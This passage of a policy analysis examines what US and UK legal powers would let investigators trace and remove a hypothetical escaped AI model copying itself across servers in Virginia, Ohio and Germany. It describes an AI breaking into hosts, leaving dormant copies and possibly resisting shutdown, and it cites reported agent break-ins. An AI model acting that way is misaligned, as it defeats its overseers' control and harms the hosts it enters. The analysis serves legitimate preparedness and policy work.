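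The first status report is due by February 8, 2027, and one of its two recipients is the national cyber director. Sean Cairncross, who holds that post, is leaving the government after clashes with other officials over AI security, as Geller (2026) reported in *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross leaving the government*.

Congress has been considering a separate military program. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee added to its annual defense bill a pilot that would let contractors carry out "cyber access operations" under Cyber Command, according to *Senate FY27 NDAA Opens Door to Contractor Cyber Operations* (Isenberg, 2026). Some supporters considered the pilot critical to competing with China, while *American Hackers-for-Hire Proposal Sparks Heavy Criticism* (Waterman, 2026) described a hostile reception.

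No public account shows whether the pilot has survived. The defense bill still seemed open to changes in early November, when 35 industry groups were lobbying Congress over the information-sharing law, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections*. Even if the pilot has survived, a program under a military command would be a poor way to search a university in Ohio, because the military generally may not enforce criminal law at home.

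### Could the program be used against a rogue AI?

On the facts known so far, the California company's model doesn't fit the White House memorandum's definition of a target, a "foreign group that conducts cyber-enabled crime". The company built the model in California, and copying itself to Germany doesn't obviously make it foreign. The memorandum doesn't define "group", but the word normally means people, and applying it to three copies of a program would be an unusual use of it. If nobody intended the break-ins, there may be no crime either.

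The Virginia and Ohio machines raise another problem because they are in the United States. A company that reached either by accident would have to stop. The government could get a warrant first, but the program would still need a foreign group to target. If the FBI already had a warrant for the Ohio server, it could search the server and bring in private experts to help, without using the program.

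The German machine could be a target if a foreign gang had stolen the weights or was posting the commands in the repository, because the gang would be the foreign group and the model its tool. The German host's innocence wouldn't necessarily prevent the operation, since the memorandum explicitly defines surveillance to include entering a system without its owner's permission. A gang could also become a target later by finding the repository and taking control of copies that had escaped by accident.

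If an American employee had stolen the model instead, the program couldn't be used even in Germany. The thief wouldn't be a foreign group, and a server the thief ran from home might count as a system under a US person's control. A contractor that discovered this during an approved operation would have to stop.

A foreign developer wouldn't automatically be a target either. Suppose a model escaped from a French company and attacked American hospitals. The company is a foreign group, but it isn't conducting crime if its staff never meant the model to attack anyone. The program would be much easier to use against a foreign gang that downloaded a model like Qwen and deliberately sent it to break into American computers. It therefore suits an AI that criminals use for attacks better than one that has escaped.

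These distinctions are hardest to apply in the first hours, when nobody knows who is responsible. The FBI can get a warrant against an unknown hacker. Under the memorandum, the government can assume that a foreign group isn't an arm of a foreign state, but it can't assume that an unknown attacker is foreign. The program's directors would need some evidence of that, such as the login addresses of the account that posts the commands, before they could approve anything.

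If that evidence appeared, the California company could help without joining the program. It could give threat information from its normal business to a participating company, which could then propose an operation. But Cooper and Chertoff note that the memorandum gives companies no new legal protection for sharing such information. The California company would have to rely on existing law, including the 2015 information-sharing act if it is still in force.

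The directors would then have to coordinate with each other and with other agencies before approving the operation in writing. At 50 minutes per hop, the copy might have left Germany by the time they finished. The memorandum doesn't say whether one approval could cover every foreign server a gang's model might move to, so the operating procedures might allow a longer chase. But if the copy moved from Germany to a server in Texas, the contractor couldn't follow it there without any further authorization US law required.

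## What new authority and safe harbors would a lawful trace need?

If the Ohio university refuses access to its server and the evidence shows that the model escaped by itself, the FBI may have no lawful way in unless somebody's life is in danger. This is the most serious gap in US law. Congress could close it by letting judges issue warrants to investigate AI accidents, as they already can for fires that may be accidental, without letting any company enter a stranger's computer. Most of the other gaps need smaller changes, and hosts could close some of them by contract.

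Lawmakers have talked more about punishing AI companies than about finding their models. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes an October debate over whether the CFAA, Federal Trade Commission rules or a new federal law could make companies liable for their agents' break-ins. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that by early December, House Democrats were planning investigations and new rules, while Republicans complained that the government wasn't enforcing existing laws.

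### Keep the law and cooperate better

The Justice Department promised on December 3 to prosecute AI misconduct but said it would not be a "general regulator" of the technology, according to *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026). The department expects companies to have internal controls that detect problems quickly. The FBI wants to conduct operations against hackers more often and warn victims sooner, according to *New FBI cyber strategy seeks faster action against hackers, larger industry role* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

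The July case is the best argument against changing the law. OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their two incidents by sharing evidence voluntarily, and neither needed a new power. Congress could make such sharing safer by renewing the 2015 information-sharing act for years instead of weeks. Hosts could also sign agreements in advance that name who may access their systems, what they may copy and whom to call at night. This suggestion is an inference, not a published proposal, but such agreements would save hours in tracing a model that moves every 50 minutes.

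Cooperation fails when a host hasn't noticed the break-in, as with two of the victims in Anthropic's July disclosure, or doesn't want the company on its server. It also fails if the developer decides to say nothing.

### Write AI into the government's powers

*Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026) argues that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in, and that Congress may need to act. The specific amendments below are inferences from gaps in existing statutes.

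The easiest change would be to the trespasser exception, where Congress could extend the definition of a trespasser to an automated system that accesses a protected computer without authorization. The FBI could then monitor the copy's traffic with the university's permission, even if no person was behind it.

Congress could also widen emergency disclosure to let providers give the government the contents of an account when a program is spreading to other computers without permission. It could borrow some wording from the emergency rule for recording addresses, which already covers ongoing attacks on computers, but it would have to drop that rule's condition that the attack is a crime.

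Warrants are harder to fix because Rule 41 requires a crime, so one solution is to create a new offense. Mishcon de Reya asks whether Britain should make it an offense to negligently or recklessly release a system that can cause real cyber harm. A similar American offense would often give the FBI a crime to cite in its warrant application. It would also make the developer a suspect whenever a model escaped, so the developer might report fewer escapes and its engineers might stop helping investigators.

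The other solution is a warrant that doesn't require a suspected crime, modeled on the warrants used to investigate fires. One way to keep the developer talking comes from air accidents, where federal law bars the use of the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in lawsuits for damages. A similar rule for AI accidents would give a company's engineers less reason to refuse an interview, though the company's own logs could still be used in court.

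The main danger of these amendments is that loose wording would cover ordinary software. For example, a search engine's crawler that enters a badly configured server is also an automated system acting without authorization. New powers also don't give the FBI more staff.

Congress may not pass anything soon. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, surveyed 24 US experts on 11 kinds of legal and policy measures. The experts thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely within five to ten years, but they were more hopeful about voluntary standards and incentives to find and disclose risks. The study also suggests that legal safe harbors for researchers could help. The survey took place in January and February 2025, before the 2026 break-ins, so its political forecast may be out of date.

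In Britain, *Alex Sobel's amendment*, proposed by the Labour MP, would allow regulations that let a minister order the shutdown of data centers, or of AI systems in them, during an "AI security or operational emergency". The power wouldn't require a crime. A shutdown would stop a copy of the AI but wouldn't help anyone trace it. Shutting down a whole data center would also cut off its other customers and erase the contents of the machines' memory.

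The British government is moving more slowly. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced in October that the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute were working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. It warned that such an incident could spread faster and further than the emergencies governments are used to. A week later, the government proposed an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to help it learn how AI security incidents happen, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Later regulations will set out the details.

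### Let vetted companies act under supervision

CSIS wants the government to use companies against foreign cybercriminals because some companies have intelligence capabilities close to a state's. The August memorandum doesn't cover a model that escaped from an American company by accident. Congress could create a similar program for rogue AI and allow the program to operate on machines in the United States under a judge's warrant. CSIS doesn't propose this, so the extension is an inference.

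Such a program would ease the shortage of investigators who can analyze a frontier model. The government could keep several firms under contract and choose one with no stake in the incident. Then the California company would not have to search the computers of people who might sue it, and the university might be more willing to cooperate with the chosen firm than with the company.

CSIS identifies several problems that a rogue AI program would share:

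- A company could accidentally disrupt an American or allied intelligence operation against the same target. Somebody has to check for conflicts without revealing classified information.
- The legal basis is unsettled. Offensive operations have traditionally relied on military or intelligence powers, but some of this work looks more like law enforcement.
- Several congressional committees could claim to oversee the program, and some issues might fall between them.

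The necessary checks take time, which is the main weakness of this option against a moving model. A contractor that needs written approval for every machine may be no faster than the FBI. The government could approve a class of machines in advance, but it would have less control over what the contractor did on each one.

### Give responders a defense for limited acts

A statutory defense would let a responder act first and justify the action afterwards. Tom Graves's bill would have given one to American victims of persistent intrusions. The CyberUp Campaign, which lobbies to reform British computer crime law, wants one for security professionals.

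The case for a defense is strongest for small acts, such as checking whether the German machine still responds, or keeping a public file of stolen passwords long enough to warn the people they belong to. These acts do little harm, and a responder who has to consult a lawyer about each one may lose the trail. A defense for logging in to strangers' machines is much harder to justify, because the responder would decide alone whether the conditions were met. Mishcon de Reya warns that a malicious actor could pose as someone trying to keep systems secure.

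The nearest thing to a defense in the United States is a policy on when prosecutors should bring charges. The Department of Justice's *9-48.000*, a section of its manual for prosecutors, tells them to decline a CFAA case if the defendant was doing good-faith security research and meant to. The department introduced the policy in May 2022, and the manual still carried that version in May 2026. The definition has three conditions:

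- The person accesses a computer "solely" to test, investigate or correct a security flaw or vulnerability in good faith.
- They work in a way designed to avoid harming individuals or the public.
- They use what they learn primarily to make that class of devices, machines or online services, or the people who use them, safer or more secure.

The California company would have trouble meeting the "solely" requirement. An engineer who logged in to the Ohio server just to find out which flaw the copy had used might qualify, but probably wouldn't if the engineer also wanted to recover the weights, find the next copy or prepare for a lawsuit.

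Under another part of the policy, which is more useful to the company, prosecutors shouldn't charge someone with unauthorized access unless that person knew the facts that made the access unauthorized. If a university technician wrongly told the engineers that they could log in, the engineers would have a good argument against being charged. But they would have to leave once the university's lawyers clearly told them in writing to stop.

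Defendants can't enforce the policy, and the department can change it without asking Congress. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* points out that the policy doesn't affect civil suits under the CFAA or state computer crime laws. The university could still sue, Ohio could still prosecute, and the policy doesn't bind German prosecutors.

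### Safe harbors for testing AI

HackerOne, which runs programs that reward people for reporting security flaws, has tried to extend this kind of protection to AI. Its chief legal and policy officer, Ilona Cohen, said the Justice Department's policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. In January, HackerOne (2026) introduced a voluntary Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. Organizations that adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing of their AI as authorized and not to take legal action over it. They also waive some of their terms of service and support researchers if a third party brings a claim.

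HackerOne's safe harbor covers only AI systems that the adopting organization owns or controls, according to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) has proposed that Congress create a safe harbor for research on generative AI platforms. Either protection could help outsiders study the original model in California and predict what its copies might do, but the company still couldn't promise anyone access to a university's server.

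But the university could make a similar promise about its own server. It could announce that members of a national response team may log in to look for a named set of files, as long as they report what they find and touch nothing else. That would be authorization under the CFAA, so it would require no new law. This is an inference from the HackerOne framework. Few universities would make the same offer to any company that asked.

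Existing company policies could serve as a model for limiting such access. Under Anthropic's disclosure policy, researchers may take only the steps "minimally required" to prove that a vulnerability exists, and they must not remove or delete data.

### Britain's narrow defense

In February 2026, the Conservative spokesman Ben Spencer called for a review of whether the UK's Computer Misuse Act needs a defense for legitimate cyber research (TheyWorkForYou, *New Clause 18*, 2026). MPs withdrew that proposal and a related one after assurances from ministers, according to the CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as CMA Amendments withdrawn at Committee Stage from CSR Bill*. In May the government said it would include reform of the Act in a National Security Bill. The CyberUp Campaign called this a turning point, but said the test was whether the defense would cover both vulnerability research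 and threat intelligence (*Campaign welcomes King's Speech commitment to update the Computer Misuse Act*). The government also plans new police powers, including a Cyber Crime Risk Order, according to DLA Piper (2026).

People briefed on the May proposal expected it to fail that test. According to The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, the defense would cover only scanning internet-facing systems. Researchers would have to be British nationals with accreditation from the UK Cyber Security Council, which only about 300 people have. They would have to do the scanning themselves and stop as soon as they found a vulnerability. The proposal didn't address scanning by AI agents. The Home Office said it was still refining its plans.

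Under those terms, an accredited British responder could check which services the German machine offers. Logging in would remain a crime in Britain, as it is for threat researchers who enter attackers' systems today. When one researcher told a senior police officer about entering a criminal's network, the officer replied that prosecutors would take the public interest into account. Industry groups answered that a company can't rely on such an assurance to buy insurance or instruct its staff.

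Supporters of reform have proposed to Parliament a broader defense for people who prove that their acts were necessary to detect or prevent crime, or that the public interest justified them. Only the public-interest part clearly suits tracing a model that escaped by accident, since there may be no crime to detect. That part is also vaguer, and the government worries that a broad defense would give criminals legal cover.

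### Plans for a loss of control

Published plans for handling a loss of control focus more on readiness than on search powers. Gruetzemacher summarizes several in a sentence or two each. One RAND plan emphasizes organizational readiness and coordination, and another covers the institutions a government needs before it can respond. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI models, has written a more specific playbook. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has developed a way to model the threat and examined gaps in the UK government's preparedness. Gruetzemacher mentions no power to enter someone else's computer in these summaries, but they are so short that this is weak evidence of what the full plans contain.

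Gruetzemacher's framework separates accidents from cases where an AI intentionally undermines human control. For accidents, it recommends circuit breakers, automatic cutoffs set up in advance like those that halt trading on a stock exchange. Governments and companies could introduce these now with fairly little political difficulty. If an AI resists, officials would first isolate particular systems, then shut down networks and, in the worst case, power supplies. Preparing for that requires "national security-level authorization frameworks", but the paper's executive summary doesn't specify who would authorize what.

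The distinction is difficult to use as a legal test. In the first hours, nobody may know whether the California company's model is resisting control or following a badly written instruction. If the law gave investigators different powers in the two cases, they would have to decide which case they faced before examining the server. It would be better to give them the same initial powers in both cases and stronger ones only if the model resisted.

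Gruetzemacher also warns that officials who relax containment too early could let the AI return, since it may have left dormant copies on other devices. Legal authority therefore has to continue after the known copies have stopped. The paper says a response across borders will need "either coordination or unilateral violations of other nations' sovereignty", but does not choose between them.

Other researchers want states to require executive approval and a written risk assessment before they use autonomous agents in high-risk hacking operations. That rule would also make sense for a government that uses its own AI agents to pursue a rogue one.

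### What would a statute have to decide?

The choices below are inferences from existing laws and past operations, not the terms of any bill.

1. The trigger. The law could apply when an AI system has entered a computer or copied itself there without the host's permission, whether or not a person intended this. That wording would cover the July agents, whose files stayed on other companies' systems after OpenAI had stopped the model.

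2. The standard of proof. Reasonable suspicion might justify making a host preserve data and disconnect a machine for a day or two. A search should require probable cause that the machine holds the AI or evidence of what it did. Deletion can't be undone, so investigators should also have to show that they have copied the evidence and that disconnecting the machine isn't enough.

3. Approval. A judge should approve searches, by phone if necessary. If there is no time, a senior official could approve one and go to a judge within 48 hours, the limit that already applies when police record addresses in an emergency. A single warrant might cover every US computer on which investigators find the same model over three days. The FBI's botnet warrants come close to this, but some judges would hesitate to authorize searches of machines that the model hasn't reached yet.

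4. Permitted and forbidden acts. Investigators could isolate the machine, copy the model and its logs, record the addresses it contacts and then delete it. The law should forbid them to read unrelated files or use passwords found on one machine to enter another. It should also ban cleanup programs that spread by themselves.

5. Notice. Officials should normally phone the host before they enter. Email is a poor choice, because a copy on the university's network might read it. If a warning would ruin the operation, they should tell the host within days. The 60-day delay the FBI sought in the Volt Typhoon operation would be too long for a university that has to check whether anyone took student records.

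6. Data handling. The California company needs addresses, times, hashes and commands. It doesn't need the university's disk. An independent examiner could compare the weights, and the agency would have to guard any copy it kept as carefully as the developer guards the original.

7. Compensation. The host should not have to pay for an outage caused by somebody else's model. Congress could make the owner pay even if it had been careful, with a public fund for cases where nobody can identify the owner. It would also have to decide whether a host that helps is safe from its own customers' lawsuits.

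8. Review and expiry. The government should publish how many machines it entered and how many mistakes it made. The power should expire after a few years unless Congress renews it. Congress did this with the trespasser exception, which it passed in 2001 with an expiry date and made permanent in 2006.

### What if a company calls a rival's system rogue?

A developer could use such a law against a competitor by telling a judge that the competitor's agent, running on a cloud server, was an escaped copy of the developer's own model. If the judge believed this, the developer could learn how the competitor's system worked, and the competitor's customers would lose service during the search.

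Companies already argue about which agents are allowed where, as Amazon and Perplexity did. If a statute covered every AI that acts without a host's permission, Amazon might have been able to call Perplexity's shopping assistant rogue.

An honest company could also be mistaken about where a system came from. Many developers build on the same open-weight models, so two unrelated systems can have similar weights. A partial match wouldn't prove that a system had escaped from a particular company's servers.

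The judge could reduce these risks by having officials contact whoever claims to operate the system before any search. If the operator showed that it controlled the system and could switch it off, the accident power would no longer apply. The accusing company should have to swear to its evidence and should never receive the other side's weights. The Defend Trade Secrets Act already gives victims of a wrongful seizure a prompt hearing and a right to damages, and a rogue AI statute could copy both.

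Officials might also misuse the power. In June, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic about 90 minutes to restrict two of its models. If the law defined "rogue" loosely, a government could use it to get into the servers of a developer it disliked. Requiring officials to convince a judge first and publish each search afterwards would make that harder to do in secret.

### The hypothetical, host by host

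The Virginia cloud provider needs the least help from Congress. It can already isolate the machine, suspend the account and tell the company who rented it. Under § 2703(f) of the Stored Communications Act, the FBI can make the provider preserve its records for 90 days just by asking, and the stolen card gives the bureau a crime to cite in a warrant application.

Under current law, the provider may not feel safe telling the weights' owner whether they are in the account. Congress could add an exception to § 2702 that lets a provider confirm a hash match to the owner and delete the matching file. The provider could also try using its terms of service to have every customer agree to such checks in advance. A fraudster using someone else's card, or a model, is unlikely to challenge the check, though a court might doubt that either gave valid consent.

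The FBI can send the same kind of preservation request to the platform that hosts the code repository. The platform may also choose to give the company the addresses of machines that fetch the commands. If it refuses, the company has to sue for them and the FBI needs legal process, which may again depend on a crime. The narrowest change is to let the accident warrant cover connection records as well as servers.

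With the Ohio university's written consent, the company can examine the server, monitor its traffic and remove the copy under the 2015 act. The act expires on December 11 unless Congress renews it. Without consent, the FBI can get a warrant while a human thief remains a likely explanation. The accident warrant would cover cases where a thief is no longer a likely explanation. A short order to disconnect the server would prevent further hops from Ohio while the FBI prepared its application. Neither change would give the company's engineers access without the university's consent.

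Congress can't authorize a search in Germany. The German host can act on its own machine, and the police there may be able to order the host to disconnect the copy to avert a danger. Getting technical information back to the United States is difficult when nobody suspects a crime. The Second Protocol to the Budapest Convention needs only one more ratification to enter into force, but it, too, is for criminal investigations.

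The narrowest change is an agreement between the two countries' police. Each would deal with an escaped AI on its own territory and send the other the hashes, times and server addresses, without personal data. Sekoia's PlugX website shows that this division of work is practical, although PlugX spread through USB drives and couldn't choose new servers to break into. The agreement wouldn't cover a copy that moved to a third country, where investigators would have to start again by emailing the host.
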